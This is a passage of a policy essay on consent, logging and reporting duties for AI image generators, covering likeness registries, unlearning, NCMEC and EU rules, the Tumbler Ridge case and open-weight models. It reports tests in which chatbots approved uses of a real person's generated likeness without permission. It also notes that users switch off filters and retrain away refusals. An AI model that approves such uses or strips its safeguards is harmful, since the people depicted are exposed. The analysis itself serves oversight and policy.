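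ByteDance's version does allow other people. Comfy's *Unlock Seedance2.0 real human video generation* explains that uploading a portrait produces a link, and whoever opens it completes a liveness check of under thirty seconds. The system then issues one identifier for the person and another for the image. APIYI, a reseller, says that the subject must do the scan and that the image identifier never expires. A permanent identifier is hard to reconcile with the European idea of specific consent. If the classmate scanned her face for the astronaut video, the same identifier would presumably still work for a video she would have hated.

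If a service for intimate images sent the classmate a link like this, she would learn that somebody wants to make such an image of her. That would be a useful warning, but sending the link could also be a new way to harass her. The check would also pass if her boyfriend held the phone in front of her and insisted, because liveness software can establish that she was there but not that she was free to say no.

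### Registries and licences

With a registry, people instead enrol once and services look them up. YouTube runs a similar system to find fakes. A creator over eighteen submits a government ID and a selfie video, and software searches newly uploaded videos for that face. The creator receives any matches and can ask for removal, though YouTube considers parody and satire before agreeing. The software misses some fakes and also flags real footage. YouTube keeps the creator's legal name, selfie video and face template for up to three years after the last sign-in, unless the creator withdraws first.

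It is harder to decide how to treat people who never enrolled. If a generator blocks only registered faces, the classmate has no protection until she hears of the registry and submits her passport. Blocking everyone who has not granted a licence would protect her by default, but it would also stop people from making a picture of their grandmother as an astronaut without enrolling her. Actors have more reason to enrol. Scientific American described how Sora's cameos might become a library of likenesses whose owners set terms and a price.

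A licence is useful only if the service that receives it applies it correctly. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) proposes five controls, each with a test. If an actress licenses her face for one skincare advertisement, *scope* means the system blocks a request to use it in a film. *Provenance* means people can trace where an image came from, without treating its origin as permission. *Attribution* means the output carries its AI label and the relevant rights information. *Settlement* means the record of uses matches what she was paid. *Revocation* means the system refuses new uses after she withdraws consent.

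Ren tested three of these (scope, provenance and revocation) in November 2026, using photos of the author and 1,014 runs on the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. In the main task, each system acted as a reviewer and received an image, a planned use, a licence record and the rule that a real person's likeness needs valid permission for the stated purpose. It had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification. In some cases the record showed permission, a refusal, a withdrawal or permission for a different purpose. In others it was missing, with or without a note that the person had agreed verbally.

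When given the rule, the systems allowed all 60 permitted uses in the core test and none of the 300 others. They never wrongly allowed a use in 540 runs across all variations of the experiment.

Ren then removed the rule and asked for an advertising brief and caption, with the record shown for reference. The systems still wrote the material in 12 of 75 runs without valid permission. ChatGPT wrote nine of these, each with a caveat. No system wrote the material after the person had refused or withdrawn permission, but systems did so in five of the fifteen runs where the requester claimed to have verbal permission, which, like the ticked box, is only the requester's word.

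When no licence existed, the systems allowed none of 29 uses if the image had no label, 5 of 30 if a label recorded the image's origin, and 8 of 30 if the label also named the requester as the copyright holder. All thirteen errors involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, and each time the system answered that such an image showed no real person. One wrote that "no real person's likeness authorization is required". When a refusal was on file, the label made no difference.

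China and the EU both require providers to mark AI output, so a provider making this mistake could use the required label as an excuse. A fake picture of the classmate still depicts her. Ren points out that New York draws this line correctly, because its advertising law on "synthetic performers" covers only invented people who are not recognisable as anyone real. A provider could easily avoid the error by stating in its policy that generated likenesses count.

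The experiment was small, with one face, one generated portrait and three runs of each combination. The systems returned only decisions or text, never pictures. Ren has a commercial project on licensed likenesses with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business. Ren also used Anthropic's Claude to run the tests, in which another Claude was a subject. The licence records were only text in the prompt, which is a larger limit for the classmate's case. The systems could read a permission well, but somebody still had to establish that it was genuine. In two runs, Claude withheld approval of a licensed use, in part because the record didn't show whose likeness the generated portrait was. Those runs counted as errors, but a provider would be right to ask whose likeness it was.

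### Taking consent back

Consent is simplest to withdraw while it exists as a stored file. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says that deleting the recordings removes the face and voice data for that avatar and prevents new videos. Videos the user has already published stay up until the user deletes them separately. Similarly, withdrawing consent under the GDPR does not make earlier lawful use unlawful. Sora went further by letting people delete other users' videos of their characters, but it could not control copies that had already been downloaded.

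A trained model is much harder to correct, because the influence of the classmate's photo is spread across its parameters. Removing her pictures and retraining from the beginning would work, but it would cost about as much as the first training. Researchers therefore try "unlearning", adjusting the finished model until it no longer produces images of a particular person.

*Unlearn in Context* (2026) tried to erase ten celebrities at once, and separately the video-game character Mario, while keeping other figures intact. Another AI model scored how much the results still resembled the target, from 0 to 100. For Mario, the new training method cut the score from 12.7 to 8.6 with one existing technique and from 11.0 to 6.0 with another. This is progress, but a court that orders a company to delete someone will expect more complete removal.

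This kind of unlearning suits famous people, whom users request by name. But the model may have no information about the classmate until the student uploads her photo. In such a system, an encoder turns the photo into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes the face, and the generator draws a picture *D*(*z*, *t*) from those numbers and the text request *t*. This process still works if the provider deletes her from the training data.

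*IREU* (2026) changes the encoder instead. It trains the encoder so that photos of the protected person produce numbers close to those of an invented face, while photos of other people still produce their own numbers. The student would still get a picture of an astronaut, but with the invented face instead of his classmate's. The change can also affect people who resemble her because, as *PIU* (2026) explains for a related type of model, faces lie along continuous scales and don't have separate entries like words in a dictionary. The method also requires photos of the classmate, and every provider would have to repeat it for each person who asked.

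For her purposes, a filter on uploads is probably the more practical remedy. Unlearning is worth more to someone like Cranston.

### The dead, children and public figures

A dead person can't record a consent statement, so any check has to establish who may consent for them. Sora had no such step at first. OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's presenter Mister Rogers only after protests from estates and an actors' union, according to Scripps News. A provider could require documents from an estate, but heirs can disagree, and many people leave no estate that would respond.

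If the Person in the photo may be a child, the provider needs to know that person's age, which checking the user's age doesn't reveal. If the classmate were fifteen, no consent could make the nude lawful. For harmless pictures, a parent would usually decide, and the provider would then have to verify the parent. Google and YouTube avoid this by limiting avatars to adults. YouTube also limits likeness detection to adults, although its software scans children's faces while looking for enrolled creators. A sixteen-year-old whose classmates keep posting fakes of her can't enrol, so she has to find each video and complain.

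Consent checks could protect public figures too well, since a politician will not approve a cartoon of himself as a baby. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that people have authority over the use of their biometric identity to generate new images. It tests this claim against cases where asking permission seems unnecessary, such as an animator's crude caricature of a politician or a customer showing a hairdresser a stranger's photo. Both would be wrong if every use of a face needed consent.

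According to the paper, the wrong lies in taking over someone's likeness, not in fooling the audience, which fits the classmate's case. The paper also suggests a workable boundary, with consent needed for realistic machine-made replicas but not for drawings or caricatures. That rule would still hinder realistic satire. Sora, for example, tried to block depictions of public figures unless they had enrolled themselves, so a satirist needed the target's cooperation.

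### A new record to prove the old one

A live check requires the classmate to let a company measure her face so that it can determine whether another use of her face was acceptable. This is worst for her if she wants nothing to do with AI services, because she may have to let several of them measure her face before they believe that she objects.

The European and Illinois rules on biometric data normally require the depicted person to agree to the scan itself, so the provider needs her consent to the scan before it can check whether she consented to the depiction. Saygili and colleagues ask for this separate agreement to the biometric comparison.

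Searching for one person's face also involves scanning people who haven't agreed to it. To find its enrolled creators, YouTube scans other people's faces in each new video, then discards the results for everyone who doesn't match. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis and says that it can't identify those people. A regulator might still ask whether comparing a stranger's face with the list counts as a biometric search of her, even if she doesn't match.

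Providers can partly choose how long the record lasts. The Turkish service computes its voice measurements in memory, never stores them, and deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training. It must keep the cloned voice for as long as the customer uses it. Google keeps avatar recordings until the user deletes them or leaves them unused for three years. It needs them to make new videos and may use them for safety work, sometimes with human reviewers.

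A service that only wanted proof of consent could keep much less. It could compare the classmate's live face with the uploaded photo once, delete the recording and measurements, and keep only a signed receipt with the date, the permitted use and a digital fingerprint of the photo. An auditor could use the receipt to confirm that a check took place and which photo it covered. But if the classmate later said that the face on camera was a deepfake, the company would have deleted the only recording that could prove it.

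## What do logs and reports achieve?

When the classmate takes the picture from the group chat to the police, the police have an image file and perhaps a suspect. The image service may be able to tell them who made the picture and how, only if it kept the right records. The service may also have noticed the student's request at the time, and in some cases the law then requires it to alert someone.

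### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Which account made the request, and perhaps whose it is | Who was typing |
| Time and IP address | When the request came, and through which connection | Which person in the household sent it |
| Prompt | What the user asked for | Whether he got it |
| Uploaded photo | Whose picture he started from | Whether she agreed |
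| Output | What the service produced | What he did with it |
| Fingerprint of the output | Whether a file found elsewhere came from this service | What the picture shows |

The prompt matters most if the case comes to trial. Under German criminal law, the authorities have to prove that a user who generated CSAM did so deliberately, and a prompt asking for exactly that image is strong evidence of intent (Mojica-Hanke et al.). A logged prompt can also clear a user, for example if the student had asked for an astronaut and the model had instead generated a nude image of his classmate.

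A service can link a picture to an account without keeping the picture. It could store only the account number, the time and a hash, or fingerprint, which is a short string of characters that software computes from the file. An ordinary cryptographic hash is always the same for the same file and completely different if even one pixel changes. If the police later sent the service the classmate's file, it could recompute the hash and look up the account.

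This fails if the student shared a screenshot or the chat app compressed the image. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes better because it describes roughly what an image looks like, so the service can search for near matches. But somebody has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match, and a loose threshold also matches innocent pictures.

Routine records, such as account and connection data, are often the most useful. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, sorts these reports by whether the police can act on them. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, an actionable report usually contains user details, the imagery and a possible location. The user details and location can come from account and connection data, which reveal much less about a person than months of conversations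 do.

For a log to be useful, the provider must also still have it when somebody asks for it. If the classmate first sees the picture after seven months, even a provider that kept its records for China's six-month retention period may have deleted them.

### Reporting without searching in the United States

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know about it. Under federal law, CSAM includes computer-generated images that nobody could tell from a picture of a real child in a sexually explicit scene. The provider would have to report such a fake of the classmate if she were fifteen, but she is nineteen, so section 2258A does not require a report.

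The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. It also made providers preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days, because investigators often needed longer than that to reach a case. NCMEC received 158 percent more reports of enticement in 2025 than in 2024, and 323 percent more of child sex trafficking. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the new law, so it doesn't mean the crimes became that much more common.

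Providers do not have to search for this material. One reason is constitutional. If the government ordered a company to search, a court might treat the company as a government agent, and the search would then normally need a warrant. Companies can therefore choose not to search, which leaves them with little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted a report in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

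Section 2258A also leaves most of a report's contents to the provider's discretion, so a company can comply by filing a report that contains almost nothing. The section doesn't require human review either, although such review can help the police. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that officers needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known CSAM but no employee had viewed.

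### Threats to life under the Digital Services Act

The EU's duty covers a wider range of crimes. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The Act's recitals give child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism as examples. A fake nude of an adult probably doesn't qualify unless the person who made it is also threatening the person depicted. Like US law, the Act imposes no general duty to monitor users.

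The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users at their request, and the definition does not mention chatbots. A chatbot that saves conversations and uploaded photos seems to fit it. Its answers are harder to classify because they come from the provider's own model. Perkins Coie's *Generative AI* (2023) suggested that the Act's rules on content moderation may apply to AI tools embedded in other online services, which would include a chatbot built into a social network.

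The status of a chatbot's answers may not matter much for Article 18, because a user who plans to hurt someone reveals it in what he writes. A chatbot that saves conversations probably counts as a hosting service for its users' messages and uploads. The provider of a tool that processes each request and stores nothing has a stronger argument that Article 18 doesn't apply.

### Europe's on-and-off permission to scan messages

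A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages between people, so a messaging service needs an exception to scan them for CSAM. The EU created a temporary exception in 2021, but in March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission proposed, and talks with the member states had failed. The exception therefore lapsed after 3 April.

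Member states gave final approval to a revived version on 23 July, according to MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026). The revived version allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 but excludes services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read messages.

Nobody knows exactly how many reports were missed during the gap of almost four months. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential*, a statement by the Parliament's largest party group, estimates up to 55,000 a day. That is hard to believe, because NCMEC received about 58,000 reports a day worldwide in 2025. A large drop is still plausible. Freshfields' *An uncertain path forward* points to the end of 2020, when a similar doubt arose about whether scanning was legal. NCMEC's reports from the EU fell by more than half in the following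 months.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to scan. The member states' position leaves out compulsory scanning, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. At the end of November 2026, they still disagreed about whether voluntary scanning may look for new images and adults grooming children, as well as known material (anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026)).

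Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament insists services may scan only specific targets, and only with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the member states disagree. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but important points were still open on 2 December, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

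These rules probably don't apply to the student's request. The exception concerns messages between people, and a conversation with an image generator has a person at only one end, so the GDPR governs whether the provider may scan it. The scanning rules become relevant when he sends the result to his friends, but even then they would help only if the classmate were a child.

### What 1.5 million reports contained

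NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports were about something other than generated abuse images. The table follows the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Its figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
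| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding a prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

About one report in two hundred concerns users who generated or possessed such images, the category closest to what most people would imagine. Adding the two categories of uploads brings the total to 182,000, which is still a serious number, though it includes failed attempts.

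Before training models on pictures, Amazon used software to compare their hashes with a list of known CSAM, and it reported the matches. The reported images therefore showed real children and mostly came from old crimes. Developers have good reason to check their training data, because in 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images through the links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators.

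For months almost nobody outside the two organisations knew this. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the misunderstanding arose. In July 2025 the New York Times said, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, that 485,000 AI-related reports had been filed in the first half of the year. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports, and it later told Bloomberg that none of them concerned such material.

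The form was partly at fault because it had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for generated images, text prompts and old photographs in a training set. Amazon was more at fault. By its own account, it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced many false positives. Its reports included neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC could not separate the real matches from the mistakes. The omission is especially strange because Amazon sits on NCMEC's board and gives it cloud credits worth millions of dollars.

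Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that it scans cautiously to protect its customers, and that such scans can't provide as much detail as a consumer service can. This is partly right, because a picture collected from the public web comes without a user account. But it may come with a web address, which would let NCMEC ask the host to take it down. According to NCMEC, better submissions from Amazon and two other companies led to more takedown notices and more useful referrals to the police in early 2026.

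A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset, since Amazon loses little by discarding an innocent photo, but much less for reporting, since somebody has to read each report. Amazon could have used a stricter threshold for CyberTipline reports than for deletion.

### How many reports the police could use

Almost three quarters of the AI-related reports for 2025 contained nothing that the police could act on, and all of these came from Amazon. In another 133,000, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played. That leaves about 197,000 in which the role of AI was clear, but NCMEC doesn't say how many of those the police could use.

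The 21.3 million reports as a whole were more useful than the AI-related ones. NCMEC judged that more than 18.8 million contained enough information and referred them to the police. It classed more than 4.5 million as informational because they contained too little information or showed images already reported many times. These two figures add up to more than the total, so NCMEC presumably counted some reports more than once. More than 10 percent of the industry's reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had happened.

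AI companies did worse than most. NCMEC lists twelve companies for which more than half of the reports had that defect, and four of them offer AI services: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. If these companies logged IP addresses and included them in their reports, the police would often at least know which country to start in.

Companies also leave much generated material unlabelled. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. The checkbox therefore caused both an overcount and an undercount. The police need to know which images are generated because a photograph of a real child calls for a different investigation from a generated image of an invented one, and the real child may still be in danger.

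Some reports lead police to real children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender had direct access to the child. Reporting can help such a child more than removing the image, because it may lead police to an offender in the child's home.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

CSAM is comparatively easy to report because the image itself is illegal. A conversation about violence is usually legal, so whoever decides whether to report it has to guess what the user will do.

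On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its software detected what the company called "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026)). OpenAI had considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it.

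OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had examined the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. She wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria.

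She dated that change to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI apparently made it before the shooting. It evidently did not recheck the accounts it had already banned under the stricter rule. That would have taken much less work than monitoring anyone new, since reviewers had already identified those accounts.

The ban didn't keep her out, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has software that looks for returning users, but it found this account only after the police had published her name. An identity check might have connected the two accounts sooner if she had used her own details both times.

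British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, after dozens of claims on behalf of victims and their families. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the police and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and neither better software nor a longer log would have helped. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

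The province also asked for the chat records, and OpenAI refused. Without them, the public can't judge whether the June decision was reasonable. Logs kept by one party to a dispute mostly help that party until a court orders it to share them.

OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting users. US law lets providers disclose users' messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life, but doesn't generally require them to. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's, since a suspicion that a crime is likely is enough. If the user had lived in Europe, and if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI might have had to report her.

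### Missed attacks and false alarms

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University wants the law to cover such decisions. Its brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argues that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under online-safety rules immediately, and cites Tumbler Ridge and the Grok images. The law professor Michael Geist disagrees about reporting in particular. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) warns that if the threshold is too low, users could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. He adds that the same standard would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents.

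Arithmetic supports part of his worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 10,000 people who are not planning an attack. If the company forwarded every flag, fewer than one referral in a hundred would concern someone planning an attack.

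Human review changes this a great deal. If reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false flags and, by mistake, 10 percent of the real ones, the police receive 181 referrals, of which 81 are real. Nineteen attackers go unreported because the software misses ten and reviewers wrongly dismiss nine. The real error rates may be far worse, and O'Leary's letter does not include any error rates.

Missing an attack is a more serious mistake than raising a false alarm. A missed attack can kill eight people, whereas a needless police visit takes up an awkward half hour of a crime novelist's time. This is a reason to accept many false alarms for each real case. But the visit may be dangerous for someone in a mental crisis, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. If they do, the provider can't notice those thoughts and the chatbot can't direct them to help.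 Weak referrals can also overwhelm police forces, much as Amazon's overwhelmed NCMEC.

It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the shooting. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is possible but can't be proved. The stronger argument for referring the account is that OpenAI's reviewers could see only what she had typed, while the police could have combined the chats with what they knew from other sources, such as whether she had access to guns.

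The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require a chatbot to break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The same applies to suicide and self-harm. The bill does not expressly require calling the police, although later regulations could add measures for such emergencies. The new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

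Instead, providers would have to tell the regulator what criteria, if any, they use for notifying the police, and how often they did so. Most of this would be public, but not the circumstances of individual cases. This is close to what Geist proposed. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year.

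The published counts would show how many users a company refers each year. But the bill does not require companies to report how many accounts they considered referring and then didn't, and only that count would have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

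## Do open-weight models defeat the duties?

OpenAI could debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account only because the conversations took place on its servers. If the student instead downloads an image model and runs it on his laptop to make a nude from his classmate's photo, only he sees the photo and the result. The company that published the model can't report his request because it doesn't know he made one.

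### What a publisher can see

A company that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, cannot see who uses the model once it has been downloaded. Some publishers make people log in and accept a licence first, but this identifies only those who download the file from the publisher, and they can pass copies to anyone.

In a middle case, a company that had no part in developing a model downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access. It then sees as much of its customers' use as any other provider that hosts a model.

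| Duty | Hosted service | Downloaded weights | Weights that a third party runs as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Provider can check each account holder | Publisher can check who downloads, but not who uses the copy | The company running the model can check its customers |
| Obtain consent | Provider can ask about each picture, or refuse it | Publisher can deal with training data before release, but not with later pictures | The company can ask or refuse |
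| Log | Provider can store prompts and outputs | Publisher has download records at most | The company can log; the original publisher can't |
| Report | Provider can report what it notices | Publisher can report what it finds in training data or hears from others | The company can report what it notices |

A model can be open-weight and still reach most of its users through someone else's server. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, and found 3,930 entries for such models at just two companies that run models for paying customers. Those companies could carry out all four duties now. They don't publish usage figures, so nobody outside them knows how many images these models produced.

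### Counting the models

People rarely train an image model from scratch. They adapt a published one, often with a small add-on file trained on pictures of one person or one kind of scene, and share the result on websites called model hubs.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular hub. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag was applied loosely. More than a thousand of the variants also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers. Some makers said they had needed as few as 20 photos, and many young people have posted at least that many online.

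Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled a set of models from Civitai and a second hub, Hugging Face. About 2,000 of these depicted real people, and 96 percent of those people were women.

Only 0.2 percent of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "nude", though 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy". Civitai's rules banned suggestive depictions of real people at the time, so makers had a reason to leave such tags off, and the tags are a poor guide to what users generated. Download counts are also a poor guide, since one download may lead to no pictures or to thousands.

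Wang and colleagues looked more widely, at eight hubs up to May 2026, and found 23,947 entries. That total makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts every version and copy separately and covers a broad range of content. Three quarters of the entries concern sex or nudity of any kind, and 38 percent concern copyrighted characters (an entry can fall under several headings). In the two categories that matter most here, 935 entries offered the likeness of a real person and 1,105 offered minors in sexual contexts. An AI classifier sorted the entries by their descriptions, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 90 percent of the time.

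The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, has better evidence on what offenders prefer. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), they still prefer open models because the software runs locally and accepts any prompt. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, some trained to depict known abuse victims. Some forums ban members who try to make CSAM with hosted services like Grok, because they fear the company could trace them.

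Those bans are a backhanded compliment to logging. These offenders believe that hosted services can identify them, and they have responded by going elsewhere.

Between January and June 2026, IWF found 6,310 abuse images of children that AI had generated, already more than the 4,512 it had found in all of 2025 (Pandey 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, and that IWF's totals depend partly on where its analysts look. These counts don't show what share of the images came from open models.

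### A few months behind

In March 2026 the IWF said that open models were several months behind commercial hosted ones and that the gap was narrowing. It took the estimate from a UK AI Security Institute report on advanced AI in general, so the lag may be different for pictures and video.

On some features, open-weight models do not lag behind hosted ones. According to Wu and colleagues' list of what image models offered on 1 October 2026, Alibaba's downloadable Qwen-Image 2.1 accepted up to ten reference pictures, while its hosted Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro accepted at most three. These limits are little evidence of quality, which would need a common test to compare.

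A lag of a few months makes little difference to the classmate. IWF's analysts now find almost no flaws in AI-generated abuse imagery apart from slight blurring, so a model from last spring can make images convincing enough to humiliate her. The lag matters more for videos of several people, where models still make mistakes with limbs and eyes.

Safeguards are the larger difference. Anyone who has the weights can switch off a separate filter, and further training can undo a model's refusals or restore abilities the publisher left out. Of the 1,141 complete models Wang and colleagues collected (the rest were add-ons), only 45 included the most widely available safety filter, and eight of those 45 came with instructions for disabling it.

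Often there may be few safeguards to remove. Wang and colleagues also gave harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised models and to 18 general-purpose models on which people had built them. Another AI model rated the resulting pictures from 1 (harmless) to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07 and the specialised ones 3.12, or 3.42 on prompts within their speciality. The prompts covered violence and drugs as well as sex, so these scores don't measure nudification, but they do suggest that the original publishers could have done much more to prevent harmful output.

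### The European test, applied to a download

For general-purpose systems, the EU's ban depends partly on whether the system produces the prohibited material "without requiring significant technical modification". How this test applies to a downloaded model depends on what the student does with it.

If a user runs the model exactly as published and gets a nude image, he has modified nothing, and the publisher needs to show reasonable and adequate safeguards. The answer is probably the same if the publisher supplied a filter and he turned it off. Changing a setting is hardly a significant modification, and a filter is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard if anyone can turn it off. If he retrains the model on pornography, the original publisher should not be responsible for what it then generates.

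The hard case is a ready-made add-on that a stranger has trained and the student only has to download as a second file. The original publisher is not liable if "significant" refers to how much the model changes, but may be liable for what the stranger made afterwards if it refers to how much the user has to do. The second reading better fits the ban's purpose, which is to target tools that need no expertise. A court could limit this liability by asking what the publisher could have foreseen and prevented at release, for instance whether such add-ons already existed for its previous model.

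Publishers have two further arguments. First, the ban applies to AI *systems*, and the AI Act's recitals say a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company that releases only weights could argue that it never put a system on the market. Second, supplying a product counts as putting it on the market under the Act only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, though the product can be free. A hobbyist who uploads an add-on for fun may therefore fall outside the ban, and there are many such hobbyists. About half of the 2,804 Civitai users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model had shared just one, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

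### Criminal liability for publishing a model

In CSAM cases, German criminal law may apply to people the EU ban does not cover. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues treat the user as the main offender and ask whether the person responsible for the model aided the crime. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so the defendant would be a developer, a researcher or the head of a company. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but recognising and accepting the risk can be enough.

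The answer depends on the details of their scenario.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on the publisher |
|---|---|
| Someone else modifies the model | Liability shifts mainly to the last person who modified it |
| Safeguards are missing or out of date | May show that the publisher accepted the risk |
| The publisher advertises nudity | Helps to prove intent, if other circumstances suggest misuse |
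| The publisher advertises CSAM | Makes the intent clear |
| The terms of use forbid CSAM | No protection, and may prove that the publisher foresaw it |
| The model makes only unrealistic, artistic images | No offence if the user has no plan to spread them, but the publisher can't know that |
| The server or the publisher is abroad | German law can still apply |

According to the row on terms of use, a publisher that warns its users creates evidence against itself. This looks perverse, but saying nothing wouldn't help the publisher much. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that prosecutors could cite a developer's technical expertise alone as evidence that it knew what people do with image generators.

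A more practical problem is that the safeguards have to be up to date at each download, so a researcher who puts a well-protected model in a permanent archive in 2026 could be at legal risk by 2028 without having done anything further. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore prefer hosted models, and archives that allow models to be removed. That would protect more children, but it would favour companies that can afford servers over universities that can't. The team acknowledges that current law might unintentionally criminalise researchers who share models.

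They knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider. In the nearest precedent, a Munich court in 1998 gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned it. The analysis also covers only CSAM, so it wouldn't help the nineteen-year-old classmate.

Britain has a simpler rule for models built for abuse. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), British law now prohibits adapting models to make CSAM and distributing such models. Developers can face up to five years in prison. The United States had no federal equivalent when IWF reviewed the law in March, and the EU was still negotiating one. Because such an offence applies only to models built for abuse, it avoids the argument over what a general publisher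 should have foreseen, but it also doesn't cover general-purpose models.

### Before release

Cleaning the training data is a longer-lasting protection than adding a filter, because users can't switch back on an ability that the model never learned. As IWF explains, a model that can draw both children and sexual activity can combine the two. A publisher can make this harder by leaving one of them out of the training data.

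Other people can train a model on the sexual material its developer left out. Wang and colleagues found 26 models whose makers named their training data. Of the 22 datasets they named, seven consisted mainly of sexually explicit material and three were for deepfakes. Older models also stay in circulation. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but many users kept using the previous version, which the company could not recall.

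A developer that tests before release whether its model can generate CSAM may commit a crime if the model produces any. The IWF welcomed a British plan to let authorised bodies, including the IWF, run these tests. The results would come in time to stop a release, after which the publisher no longer has full control of the model.

### The hubs

Model hubs have most of the remaining control, because an add-on that nobody else can find does little harm beyond its maker's computer.

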